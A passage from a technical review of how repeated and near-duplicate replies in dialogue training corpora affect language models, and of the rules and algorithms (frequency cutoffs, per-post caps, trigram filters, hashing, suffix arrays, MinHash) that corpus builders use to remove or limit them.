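where R is the number of passes, N is the number of parameters and U is the number of different tokens. Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, repetition raised the held-out loss by about 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte of text. Take a model with 300 million parameters and a corpus of 1.5 billion tokens. Four passes give z = 3 × 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.6 and a cost of about 0.01 bits per byte. Sixteen passes give z = 3 and a cost of about 0.07. A model ten times as large would have ten times the z on the same corpus, which is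 why larger models tolerate fewer passes unless they also get more text. On one billion different tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

Chai and Xiong found that this formula does not hold for corpora in which only part of the text repeats. When they applied it to the repeated part, it overstated the harm about fourfold. The harm from partial repetition grew more than proportionally with the share of repeated tokens and more slowly with z. All nine mixtures in their main experiment were worse than fresh text, on web pages, books and code alike.

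Loss was also higher when the repeats were concentrated on less text. One model got half of its training tokens from text it saw twice, and another got a third from text it saw four times. Both saw the same total number of tokens and the same amount of distinct text, but the second model's loss was 0.004 bits per byte higher. The difference is very small, though it had the same sign in all 18 paired comparisons.

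The order of the copies had a much larger effect. Showing a model each portion of the data several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, compared with spreading the same repeats throughout training. This problem could arise in dialogue corpora if a developer stores all the responses to a post together and does not shuffle them well.

Repetition did more harm when the text was predictable than when it was varied. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on seven kinds of text and compared the results with each text's entropy, which is low when a few tokens account for most of the text. After 16 passes, the loss on code, which had the lowest entropy, was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point, while the loss on books had not risen. Stock replies such as "me too" and "congratulations" are presumably predictable too, but Chai and Xiong did not test dialogue.

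### When repeats are nearly free and when they are ruinous

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found repetition much less harmful than Hernandez and colleagues had. They trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters for four passes over 44 billion tokens of web text. Its held-out loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model of the same size trained once on 178 billion different tokens. Further passes helped up to about 16, but little after that, and in models trained for 44 passes the loss rose midway through training.

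Muennighoff and colleagues always repeated the whole corpus, so every text kept the same share of training. The model had about five unique tokens for every parameter, and four passes were too few to memorise them. But Hernandez and colleagues repeated a small part of their corpus about 100 times and showed the model the rest only once. This gave a few passages far more weight than the others and repeated them often enough for the model to memorise them.

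Repeating a scarce kind of text many times can still improve a model at that kind of text, as two more recent studies found. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, mixed a limited supply of German text with fresh English text and judged the models by their loss on German. They found that the German text could be repeated as many as 15 to 20 times. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, used a similar test with mathematical text, and a 520-million-parameter model did better with 8 passes than with 4 or 16. Such repetition would make sense for viral replies only if the developer wanted a chatbot that was especially good at answering viral posts.

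| Study | Repeated text | Times seen | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | whole corpus, 44 billion tokens | 4 | 8.7 billion | loss 0.5% higher than with fresh text |
| Sedova and colleagues | scarce German text, mixed with fresh English | up to 15–20 | 101 to 805 million | lowest loss on German |
| Wang and Kanamori | 100 million tokens of mathematical text, mixed with general text | 8 | 520 million | lower loss on mathematical text than with 4 or 16 passes |
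| Hernandez and colleagues | 100 million tokens, a tenth of training | about 100 | 800 million | loss like that of a model less than half the size |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues | 4.5 million tokens, a tenth of training | about 155 | 344 million | a third of the computing wasted |

Training settings also affect how much repetition harms a model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that each additional pass over a corpus does more damage than the one before. But strong weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's parameters small, reduced their measure of that damage by about 70%. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay and Chudnovsky and colleagues used very little, so repetition might harm a model with stronger weight decay less than it harmed theirs.

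### Which case do viral replies resemble?

Viral replies are closer to the harmful case, because they are a small part of the corpus that occurs many times while most of it occurs once. The best match is a comment that a developer copies hundreds of times by splitting a message tree into paths, as in DialoGPT's data, because each copy comes with the same context, much like the repeated documents in the experiments. Meena trained for 164 passes over its corpus, so even a reply that occurred there once came up more often in training than the documents that did the most harm to Chudnovsky and colleagues' largest model. But we can't estimate the damage to Meena from their results, because Meena's training repeated the whole corpus.

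The comparison is weaker when many people write the same thing. A model that memorises a document can predict every token and bring the loss close to zero, but this is not possible for a post that has many different replies. For the wedding announcement, where 400 of the 1,000 replies are "Congratulations", even a perfect model has an average loss of about 4.5 per reply, because the post does not determine which reply comes next. Memorising the replies therefore lowers the loss much less than in the calculation by Hernandez and colleagues.

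Short replies make up a smaller share of a corpus's tokens than of its replies. Suppose a corpus of a million replies contains 20,000 copies of "Congratulations", or 2% of the replies. If each copy has three tokens and the average reply has 15, the copies are only 0.4% of the response tokens. Hernandez and colleagues saw large effects on copying when 3% of the tokens were repeats, and larger effects on the held-out loss at 10%. A single slogan probably could not reach such levels, but all the stock phrases and viral posts in a corpus could together.

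The regression account suggests that replies to one post could cause the same problem even if no two are identical, so counting identical replies would miss it. The replies share the same circumstances, such as who the singer is, what the fans are like and what happened that day, so their peculiarities do not cancel out, as with the copies of the flat with the sea view. A model could then learn the habits of one fan community as if they were general rules of conversation. This would be a reason to limit the number of responses per post as well as the number of copies, but it is an inference from the analogy, and no experiment has tested it on dialogue.

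A developer cannot determine from these studies where to set such a limit. The 1,000 responses that EVA2.0 allowed per post could all be different or all be the same, whereas the experiments counted copies. The most harmful number of copies also fell from about 1,400 for a model with 34 million parameters to 155 for one with 344 million, so a limit that suits one model may not suit another.

A cap removes copies without adding other repeats, whereas Chudnovsky and colleagues kept repeated tokens at 10% of training throughout, so fewer copies of each document always meant more repeated documents. The peak they found therefore does not mean that a cap could make matters worse by lowering the repeat count to the most harmful value. If 230,000 tokens occur 3,000 times each in the largest model's corpus and a developer cuts that to 155, the repeated-token fraction falls from 10% to about 0.6%.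 That should do much less harm than 155 repeats did in the experiment, but the researchers did not train a model on this kind of capped corpus. They also measured only how well models predict documents, and a lower loss on web pages does not show that a chatbot gives better replies.

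## Do reworded near-duplicates do the same harm as exact copies?

The repetition experiments described so far used exact copies of documents. Most of the repetition under a viral post consists of variants such as "Congratulations!", "Congrats to you both" and "So happy for you two". Chudnovsky and colleagues note that web corpora also still contain near-duplicates and paraphrased templates after deduplication. How far the experimental results apply to such text depends on how much of an exact copy's effect a reworded copy has.

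### Do texts with the same meaning train a model in the same way?

Training on a text slightly changes the model's parameters. The gradient of the loss, a list with one number per parameter, determines the direction of this change. If two texts have the same gradient, training on the second repeats the effect of the first, even if they share no words.

Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, compared gradients for 1,000 educational web pages, each cut to at most 2,000 tokens. They made six altered versions of each page, three with surface changes (5% of the characters replaced, 5% of the words deleted, or every other letter capitalised) and three translated into Chinese, French and German. They then measured the cosine similarity between each version's gradient and the original's, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right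 angles. As a baseline, they used random pairs of unrelated English pages.

In weaker models, the gradients of several kinds of altered version were no closer to the original's than those of an unrelated English page. Their gradients depended mostly on superficial features such as language and capital letters. In stronger models, altered versions were consistently closer to the original than unrelated pages were. Gradient similarity also became a more accurate way to identify altered versions as training went on, and larger models reached a given accuracy in fewer steps. The same corpus can therefore be more repetitive for a strong model than for a weak one.

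However, none of the six alterations was a paraphrase in the same language, which is the usual kind of near-duplicate under a viral post. A translation can also be closer to the original than an unrelated page is and still have a much weaker effect than an exact copy. Replies to one post might have more similar gradients than web pages do, because they share a context as well as a meaning, but the study did not include dialogue.

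### Close neighbours in 190 million documents

To find out how common such redundancy is, Kazdan and colleagues ran about 190 million documents from the same collection through an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They then drew samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour.

Any larger sample will contain closer neighbours. Among web pages, the average gap between neighbours shrank along a smooth curve up to about a million documents, but beyond 10 million it shrank much faster than the curve predicted. In a corpus of 44 million machine-written documents, this faster shrinking began at about a tenth of that size. The web pages had already been deduplicated, so a corpus can be highly redundant without exact repeats, and a small sample will make it look more varied than it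 is. Close neighbours are not always duplicates, though, since two pages may just cover the same subject.

### The training runs used exact copies

Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats as a worst-case stand-in for reworded duplicates. They did not train any model on reworded duplicates because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise them.

They built pools of 100,000 to 100 million different documents and drew training texts from them at random, so a document could come up more than once. The models had 34 to 344 million parameters, and the larger ones trained on more text. With a small pool, the smallest models did about as well as with unlimited data, but larger models fell increasingly short of the trend predicted from the small ones. A developer who tests a corpus on small models would therefore underestimate how much its repetition harms larger ones. These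 results add to the evidence on exact copies, but they give only an upper limit on the harm from reworded variants.

### How many independent replies is a viral post worth?

The same researchers derived a formula for how much independent information a set of overlapping texts contains. Suppose n replies express K equally common meanings. Let ρ be the share of the variation between gradients that comes from meaning, with the rest coming from wording. Once the average gradient is subtracted, the gradients of two replies have a similarity of about ρ if the replies have the same meaning and about 0 if they don't.

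If the replies were all independent, the random part of their average gradient would have a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance for one reply. But one pair of replies in every K has the same meaning, and each such pair adds ρσ² to the sum. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes

[ nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²/K ] / n² = (σ²/n) × [ 1 + ρ(n − 1)/K ]

The effective sample size is the number of independent replies that would have the same variance:

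n_eff = n / [ 1 + ρ(n − 1)/K ]

If 10,000 replies express 50 meanings and ρ = 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 0.1 × 9,999/50 ≈ 21, so the replies are worth about 476 independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, the denominator is about 101 and the replies are worth about 99. Both values of ρ are illustrative. Setting ρ to 1 treats replies with the same meaning as exact copies.

| Replies, expressing 50 meanings | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 | Worth at ρ = 1 |
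|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83 | 50 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 334 | 91 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 476 | 99 | 50 |

Any number of replies is equivalent to at most about K/ρ independent replies. At ρ = 0.5, going from 1,000 replies to 10,000 adds the equivalent of eight independent replies, while the post gets ten times as much weight in training. This further supports a per-context cap, although the calculation rests on a simplified model of training.

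In practice some meanings are far more common than others. Kazdan and colleagues then replace the number of meanings with an effective number,

K = 1 / Σ w²

where w is the share of replies that express each meaning. The sum is the chance that two random replies have the same meaning. In the wedding example, with 40% "Congratulations" and 600 other replies, that chance was about 0.16, so K is about 6. Keeping only one "Congratulations" would raise it to 601.

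This figure is only a rough guide, because Kazdan and colleagues derived the effective-sample formula for uniform sampling, where every meaning is equally common. When one reply dominates, K mainly reflects how often that reply comes up and is a poor measure of what a model could learn from the 600 others.

K also depends on how finely meanings are divided. "Congratulations" and "May you grow old together" can count as two wishes or as two versions of one. If all 601 replies are grouped together as good wishes, K is 1. Kazdan and colleagues treat meaning as a hierarchy from broad topics to fine detail, so a model may pick up what two texts have in common at one level and miss it at another.

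### Memorisation follows wording more than meaning

*The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) measured how much altered copies help a model memorise a passage. The researchers generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted about half of them into public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared once in its original form and nine times with changes. They then trained a model on the books and tried to tell from its token probabilities which passages it had seen. The more accurately they could do this, the more the model had memorised.

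They then repeated the training with one to ten exact copies of each passage to see how many were needed to reach the same level. In one run, the original and nine copies, each with ten tokens replaced, had the same effect as 6.36 exact copies. Each altered copy therefore had (6.36 − 1) / 9 ≈ 0.60 times the effect of an exact one. The table gives averages over five runs for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

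| Change to the 100-token passage | Worth of an altered copy (exact copy = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 token replaced | 0.90 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| 20 tokens replaced | 0.45 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral-7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama-3-8B | 0.13 |

Three other models with one to three billion parameters gave similar results for replaced tokens. Wording mattered much more than meaning. A copy garbled by replacing 15 tokens with random ones was still worth 0.43, more than any of the paraphrases. The paraphrases that shared the most four-token sequences with the original also contributed the most. Shilov and colleagues do not rule out that meaning plays a part, and they note that the balance between wording and meaning could differ in larger models trained from scratch.

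Altered copies of this kind are common. In SlimPajama, a web corpus from which near-identical documents had been removed, passages with 1,000 exact copies also had, on average, about 4,000 altered copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Some come from a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template. An earlier paper by the same team, *Mosaic Memory* (2024), found that almost 30% of the duplicated passages in another corpus, The Pile, also had a version with at most four tokens replaced.

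If the same rates held for larger numbers, a slogan and 399 versions of it, each with a fifth of its tokens changed, would count as about 180 exact copies. But the experiment tested at most ten copies and used passages far longer than most replies.

These results do not contradict the gradient study. To memorise a passage, a model has to make its particular tokens more probable, and training on a translation can shift the parameters in a partly similar direction without doing so. A chatbot can also become dull without memorising any complete reply. If many people begin with "Congratulations" and all continue differently, no two replies are identical, but the model still learns to start with that word.

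The meaning of a text clearly has some effect on what a model learns. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on texts with the same meaning as questions from MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy on MuSR rose by up to 22 percentage points but stayed flat on a comparison test. With programming problems, however, the gains carried over to a second test. Training on reworded text can therefore improve a model on one narrow kind of question without making it better in general, and training on thousands of replies to one post carries the same risk.

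### When paraphrases help

There is a good case for keeping reworded variants, because a model may be able to learn from them which phrases are interchangeable, as a person does after reading thirty ways to congratulate a couple.

Varying how repeated text is split into tokens can reduce the harm from repetition, even when every character stays the same. Chai and Xiong trained a model with 45 million parameters on repeated web text, but split some words into different tokens each time. Compared with ordinary repetition, the model's loss was 0.010 bits per byte higher after 4 passes but 0.154 lower after 16. The variation therefore prevented much of the damage from heavy repetition, but made the model slightly worse when there was little repetition. If this holds for dialogue, hundreds of variants of a response should do less harm than hundreds of exact copies.

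Developers also produce paraphrases on purpose. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a 486-billion-token dataset that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) cites earlier reports that rephrased text made training about 3 times faster, or even 5 to 10 times. But *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, warns that naive rephrasing can help little or even do some harm.

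Qin and colleagues compared paraphrases with exact repeats directly, in models of 14 to 600 million parameters. A small language model rewrote each document up to 16 times, for example as a table or as questions and answers. The researchers then estimated the most that either kind of extra text could ever be worth, as a multiple of the original corpus:

paraphrases: e^30.50 × (D/N)^−1.52 × N^−1.30

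exact repeats: e^10.93 × (D/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

With 20 original tokens per parameter (D/N = 20), a model with 30 million parameters could get the equivalent of about 35 extra corpora from paraphrases and 14 from repeats. A model with 600 million parameters could get about 0.7 from paraphrases and 4 from repeats. Paraphrases were clearly better below about 50 million parameters, and repeats were clearly better above about 190 million. Extrapolating from this, Qin and colleagues expect paraphrases to become ineffective from 7 billion parameters.

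That fits the finding that stronger models get more similar gradients from texts with the same meaning, but there are other possible explanations. The model that wrote the paraphrases had only 1.7 billion parameters, and larger models may gain less from its prose than from the original pages. Chai and Xiong also object that this type of formula assumes repeats can never leave a model worse off than a single pass over the original text. In about a quarter of the runs where they could check this, repeats did leave the model worse off. The extrapolation to 7 billion parameters is therefore doubtful.

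Even where paraphrases help, they differ from viral replies in number and length. Qin and colleagues used up to 16 versions of every document in a corpus, and each document had plenty of content to reword. A viral post can attract thousands of versions of a two-word message.

### Telling useful variants from redundant ones

In the football example, Chen asks who scored and gets the replies "Li, in the last minute" and "Li did, from a corner". Both give the same answer, but each adds a different fact, which would be lost if that reply were deleted. "Congrats!!" is only another way of writing "Congratulations!", and training a model on it takes only a few examples.

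A reworded reply is worth keeping if it improves a model's replies to new messages more than a reply to some other post would in its place. Similar gradients or shared wording can suggest which rewordings are redundant, but only training can confirm it. One could train several models on the same dialogue corpus, but fill a tenth of each model's data with something different: exact copies of viral replies, other users' rewordings of them, replies to the same posts that differ in content, or replies to other posts. If the rewordings did nearly as much harm as the copies on posts the models had not seen, developers should remove both. The test would need models of several sizes, because rewordings that help a small model may be redundant for a large one.

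## Which rules do corpus builders use to remove or cap repeated responses?

Most published rules for dialogue corpora are based on things a program can easily count, not on the meaning of a reply. Some use how often a message occurs, some use the presence of common phrases, and one limits the number of responses per post.

### Deleting every copy of a common message

Adiwardana and colleagues deleted any message that was repeated more than 100 times in the data for Meena, and Bao and colleagues used the same cutoff for PLATO-2. The rule removes every copy of such a message instead of reducing the number to 100, so a reply with 150 copies would disappear completely, while all 90 copies of another would remain.

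This should remove the most common generic responses, such as "me too", which must occur far more than 100 times in hundreds of millions of messages. But neither paper specifies whether the count ignores capitals and punctuation. If it doesn't, "I don't know", "i dont know" and "I don't know..." can each have up to 100 copies in the corpus. A response with 100 copies would appear 16,400 times over Meena's 164 passes through the training data.

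A fixed limit on how often a reply can occur is stricter in a larger corpus. Suppose a reply makes up one in every ten million messages. It would occur about 68 times in PLATO-2's English data, which has 684 million messages, and the rule would keep it. In the Chinese data, which has 1.2 billion, it would occur about 120 times and be deleted.

Both teams also deleted everything below a removed message in its tree, which Adiwardana and colleagues say they did for simplicity. In the football tree, Chen asks "Who scored?", as fans do after every match, so the message could easily exceed the cutoff. Deleting it would also delete the replies by Dina, Eli and Fay, which are not repetitive. The most worrying losses are the replies to common opening lines. Read literally, the rule removes every "How are you?" and all the answers to it, although users will often say this to a chatbot. Meena still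 learned to handle greetings. In one sample conversation, selected by its developers, it answers "Hi!" with a greeting and a question. It may have learned this from longer greetings, which are less often identical.

Keeping a common message as context, but never training the model to produce it, would waste less data than removing the message. The weights of 0 and 1 in the data released with DialoGPT seem to work this way.

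### Deleting replies made of common phrases

For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues checked phrases instead of whole messages, removing a conversation if at least 90% of the three-word sequences (trigrams) in the response had occurred more than 1,000 times. "I have no idea what you are talking about" has seven trigrams. Six out of seven is only 86%, so the rule removes this reply only if all seven are common. In "I have no idea what Messi is talking about", three of the seven trigrams contain the name and are probably rare, so that one specific word is enough to keep the reply.

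However, "me too" and "congratulations" are too short to contain a trigram, and the paper does not explain how the rule treats them. For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues also required every response to contain at least one of the 50 most frequent English words, such as "the" or "of". They meant this rule to exclude other languages, but it also removes some short English replies, including "Congratulations!"

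Wang and colleagues adopted the trigram rule for their Weibo corpus, LCCC, but did not state how often a trigram must occur to count as common. They also removed replies that matched certain generic forms, such as a drawn-out "aah", and replies identical to the post. If a word or phrase occurred more than six times in one sentence, they kept one copy of it. Zhou and colleagues applied the same rules to WDC-Dialogue, the training corpus for the first EVA.

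A list of generic forms catches only phrases that somebody thought of in advance, so it will miss a fan club's new slogan. The builders also deleted tags such as "Reply @nickname:", which makes replies identical if they differed only in the tag, but none of their rules then merges the copies.

Some builders had no rule against repeated replies. Facebook trained BlenderBot, a chatbot it released in 2020, on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and listed nine reasons for removing a comment. None of them involves counting copies, looking for stock phrases or limiting the replies to a post. The rules do exclude known bots and comments of fewer than five characters, which removes some repetition, including every comment that says only "lol" or "yes". The developers also tried to reduce overused phrases during training by penalizing word sequences that the model produced more often than people do.

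### Limiting the responses to one post

For EVA2.0, Gu and colleagues added a cap of 1,000 responses per context because, they write, large numbers of similar responses "can severely harm the performance of language models". As evidence, they cite *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, in which Katherine Lee and colleagues studied web text, not dialogue.

The EVA2.0 paper does not explain why the limit is 1,000 or how the 1,000 responses are chosen. They could be a random sample, the earliest or the most liked, and each choice would train the model on a different mix of replies. For example, the earliest replies to a singer's post may come mostly from devoted fans, while the most liked may be mostly jokes.

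The cap of 1,000 responses applies to each context, which is not always a whole thread. If the context includes all earlier messages, every comment under a post starts a new context with its own cap. A post with 1,000 comments and 100 replies to each could then supply 101,000 responses under this rule. This probably matters little for EVA2.0, because most of its data came from shallow reply trees, but it would matter more on a site with long threads, such as Reddit.

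Gu and colleagues also deduplicated whole conversations. If each conversation is a post and one reply, this leaves one copy of each distinct reply to a post. Deduplication does not remove generic responses that recur under different posts. EVA2.0 has no frequency cutoff, so it relies on the older rules for those.

It is unclear whether the cap or the deduplication came first. The main text describes the cap before the rule-based cleaning, but the appendix lists deduplication among the cleaning rules and mentions the cap afterwards.

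After these steps, Gu and colleagues scored the remaining conversations and removed those below a threshold. A classifier's estimate of how well the response suits its context made up 80% of the score, and word overlap and fluency made up 10% each. If the cap keeps a random sample, it has already discarded most of a viral post's good replies. Scoring all the replies first and keeping the best 1,000 would avoid that. However, the classifier doesn't penalize repetition, so it could still give a high score to every copy of "Congratulations" under a wedding announcement.

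*ChatPLUG* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a later Chinese chatbot from Alibaba. Its cleaning steps still include the rule against generic forms and a relevance filter modelled on EVA2.0's, but no cap on repeated responses.

### One viral post under each rule

Suppose a wedding announcement gets 50,000 replies. Of these, 20,000 say "Wishing you both a lifetime of happiness", 10,000 are variants of it in 500 wordings with 20 copies each, and the other 20,000 are all different. The rest of the corpus has 950,000 pairs, which the rules don't affect. The table shows what remains on average if the cap keeps a random sample.

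| Rule | Slogan | Variants | Unique replies | Total | Post's share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 | 5.0% |
| Frequency cutoff at 100 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 3.1% |
| Keep one copy of each text | 1 | 500 | 20,000 | 20,501 | 2.1% |
| Cap of 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 400 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Cap of 1,000, then one copy of each text | 1 | 166 | 400 | 567 | 0.06% |
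| One copy of each text, then cap of 1,000 | usually 0 | 24 | 976 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The cutoff deletes the slogan but none of the variants, because each variant has only 20 copies. As in the earlier example, a random cap corrects how much the post counts relative to other posts, while deduplication mainly corrects the mix of replies to that post.

A builder who wants to use both a cap and deduplication should deduplicate first. If the cap comes first, it keeps about 200 replies that are variants of the slogan, in about 166 different wordings, so deduplication can remove few of them. The slogan and its variants then make up 29% of the remaining replies, compared with about 2% if deduplication comes first.

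If a builder deduplicates first, though, the slogan becomes one text among 20,501 and has only about a 5% chance of being among the 1,000 responses kept, even though 40% of the people wrote it. A chatbot should not always give the most common reply, but its training data should probably include that reply at least once. A builder could reserve one of the 1,000 places for it.

The trigram rule is less predictable. It deletes the slogan because each of the slogan's five trigrams occurs at least 20,000 times. "Wishing you both a lifetime of joy" shares four of the five, or 80%, and stays unless "lifetime of joy" is also common. The rule would therefore remove some variants and keep others, depending on which words people changed.

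None of these rules detects that the variants express the same wish as the slogan. EVA2.0's cap limits how many variants stay, but only because it applies to all replies alike.

### Keeping some of the copies

Corpus builders can keep several copies of a repeated reply, rather than just one or none. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent propose a rule of this kind for web text in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. The number of copies they keep depends on how often a passage occurs and how long it is.

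They derived the rule from a side effect of a common shortcut. Large corpora are often too big to search for repeated passages all at once, so developers split them into parts, called shards, and search each shard separately. Suppose a program scatters C copies of a passage at random over N shards and deletes every copy that shares a shard with another. A copy survives only if the other C − 1 copies all land elsewhere, which has a probability of (1 − 1/N)^(C−1). The average number of surviving copies is therefore

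C × (1 − 1/N)^(C−1)

Wang and colleagues count copies across the whole corpus and base their rule on this curve, with N setting how strict the rule is. With N = 100, the curve keeps about 16.5 of 20 copies, 37 of 100, and almost none of 1,000. For the wedding announcement, it would delete the slogan and keep about 8,300 of the 10,000 variants. This is close to what the cutoff at 100 does, but without a sudden jump between a reply with 100 copies and one with 101.

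The researchers then adjust the curve to delete long passages more aggressively than short ones. When they inspected repeated passages, the long ones were more often templates or copied text, while the short ones included titles and common phrases that people may have written independently. Most repeated replies in dialogue are short phrases like "me too", which strangers write without copying each other.

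That is a good reason to treat short replies leniently when the aim is to remove copied text, but a weaker one when the aim is to prevent dull chatbots, because a model trains on every "me too" in the same way whether or not anyone copied it. The method would also need changes to count such replies, because it joins short pieces of text to their neighbours until they reach a minimum length, so that titles and isolated phrases do not count as separate passages.

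Some corpus builders object to deleting any repeated lines. *OSCAR* is a collection of web pages in many languages, and *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) explains why most of its 2022 edition was published without deduplication. One reason is that a forum discussion could stop making sense if identical responses were removed. If five people vote "yes" in a thread and only the first vote stays, the reader can no longer tell who won. This objection is strong for builders who keep threads whole, but it matters less for separate pairs of context and response, because deleting one pair leaves the others intact.

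Developers of general language models usually deduplicate whole documents. For the web text in *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, removing exact copies eliminated 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. Removing near-duplicates reduced these to 9.8 billion, and a final step removed repeated boilerplate within documents. The search for near-duplicates ran separately on 32 shards, so similar pages in different shards could remain.

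We can learn little about repeated replies from these figures, because the first two steps only compare pages with each other. If a page contains a whole forum thread, those steps would not detect a reply that occurs fifty times on it.

### Removing the copies that message trees create

Copies made by cutting trees into paths are the easiest to avoid. Making one training pair for each comment, as the Meena and PLATO-2 teams did, prevents these copies without losing any comments. Developers who want longer stretches of conversation have to choose which paths to keep.

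In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) at Meta trained a general language model partly on Reddit. They kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which reduced the Reddit data by about 66%. In the football tree, this rule keeps the club's post and the messages by Chen, Dina and Fay. It is also an extremely strict cap. If nobody answers any of the 50,000 replies to the wedding announcement, the rule keeps only one.

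*The Pile* (2021), a collection of text for training language models, includes comments from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Its builders expected that using every path through a comment tree would create many near-duplicates, and that using one path per story would leave out too many comments. They therefore kept one path for each comment that directly answers the story, choosing at each step down the tree the reply that had the most replies of its own. In the football tree, this loses only Eli's comment, because Fay answered Dina and nobody answered Eli.

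*Dolma* (2024), another open collection, avoids paths by treating each Reddit post and comment as a separate document. Its builders trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on three versions of the Reddit data: separate posts and comments, partial threads, and full threads. The separate messages gave the best results on their general tests. They suspect that the artificial formatting needed to join messages into threads harmed the other models, but did not investigate. Chatbot developers could not simply copy this approach, because a model that sees each comment alone does not learn which reply belongs to which message.

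The table shows what each method keeps before any other filtering, except for the last row, which also applies *Dolma*'s minimum lengths of 400 characters for posts and 500 for comments.

| Method | Football tree | 50,000 direct replies to one post |
|---|---|---|
| Every path (DialoGPT) | 4 paths, with Chen's question in two | all 50,000 |
| One pair per comment (Meena, PLATO-2) | 6 pairs | all 50,000 |
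| One chain per direct reply (*The Pile*) | 3 chains, without Eli | all 50,000 |
| Longest chain (OPT) | 1 chain, without Ana, Ben and Eli | 1 |
| Separate messages (*Dolma*) | nothing | only those with at least 500 characters |

Most of these methods leave a viral post's direct replies untouched, so they cannot replace a cap or deduplication. *Dolma* removes almost every stock reply by dropping messages shorter than 500 characters, or roughly 90 words. Its builders still deduplicated the remaining messages, partly because of "copypasta", blocks of text that Reddit users repeatedly paste as a joke.

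## How are near-duplicates found, and do the methods work on short replies?

Comparing every pair of texts would find all the near-duplicates in a corpus, but a million replies make about 500 billion pairs, so developers use faster methods. Researchers designed most of these for web pages, and several fail on replies of a few words.

### Hashing whole messages

The simplest method finds exact duplicates. A program normalises each message, for example by converting it to lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces. It then computes a hash, a number of fixed length that depends on every character of the normalised text. Identical texts always have the same hash and different ones almost never do, so grouping messages by hash brings the copies together.

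Hashing works even on a one-word reply, but a single changed letter gives a completely different hash, so the result depends on how the text is normalised first. Tao, Abel and colleagues (2013), in *Groundhog Day*, labelled 55,362 pairs of tweets and found 2,745 duplicates. Only 1.9% of these were exact copies, and another 9.5% differed only in hashtags, links or usernames. Removing these elements before hashing would raise the share of duplicates it finds from about 2% to 11%.

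Social media replies also need rules for stretched words and emoji. Qian and colleagues shorten runs of a repeated character to two, which also suits English because shortening them to one would turn "good" into "god". If a program deletes all emoji, a reply consisting of a heart and one consisting of an angry face both become empty and count as copies. It is safer to keep the emoji and shorten only the repeats, for example from ten hearts to one.

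For web text, Wang and colleagues at Tencent replace numbers with a placeholder so that pages from the same template match. In dialogue, that would treat "See you at 7" and "See you at 9" as duplicates. They use the normalised text only for matching and keep the original in the corpus. This makes sense for replies too, because a chatbot trained on the normalised text would learn to write without capitals or punctuation.

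### Suffix arrays for shared passages

Two web pages can share a long passage and differ everywhere else, and hashing whole pages will not reveal it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) find such passages with a suffix array. They join all the texts into one string, take the suffix that starts at each position and runs to the end, and sort these suffixes alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". Because "ana" occurs twice in "banana", two suffixes begin with it, and sorting puts them next to each other. A program can therefore find every repeated string by comparing neighbours in the list.

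The array stores only the starting positions. Lee and colleagues built the array for C4, a 350-gigabyte collection of web text, in under 12 hours on one 96-core machine.

"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" sets a minimum length of 50 tokens for removing a repeated passage. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary writing. The researchers found no false positives when they inspected 25-token matches by hand, and they doubled that length to be safe. A threshold low enough to catch "Wishing you both a lifetime of happiness" would also cut common phrases out of longer, original replies.

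### MinHash

MinHash finds whole texts that resemble each other. Lee and colleagues represent each text by the set of its five-word sequences. "I hope you two have a wonderful life together" contains five such sequences, from "I hope you two have" to "have a wonderful life together". The Jaccard similarity s of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either.

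To estimate s, a program uses a hash function to turn every sequence into a number and keeps the smallest number for each text. Each distinct sequence in the two texts is equally likely to produce the smallest number overall. The two texts have the same minimum only if both contain the sequence that produced it, so the probability of a match is s.

Lee and colleagues use 9,000 hash functions and divide the resulting minima into r = 450 bands of b = 20 each. Two texts become candidates if all 20 minima agree in at least one band. One band agrees with probability s^b, so the probability that at least one does is

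1 − (1 − s^b)^r

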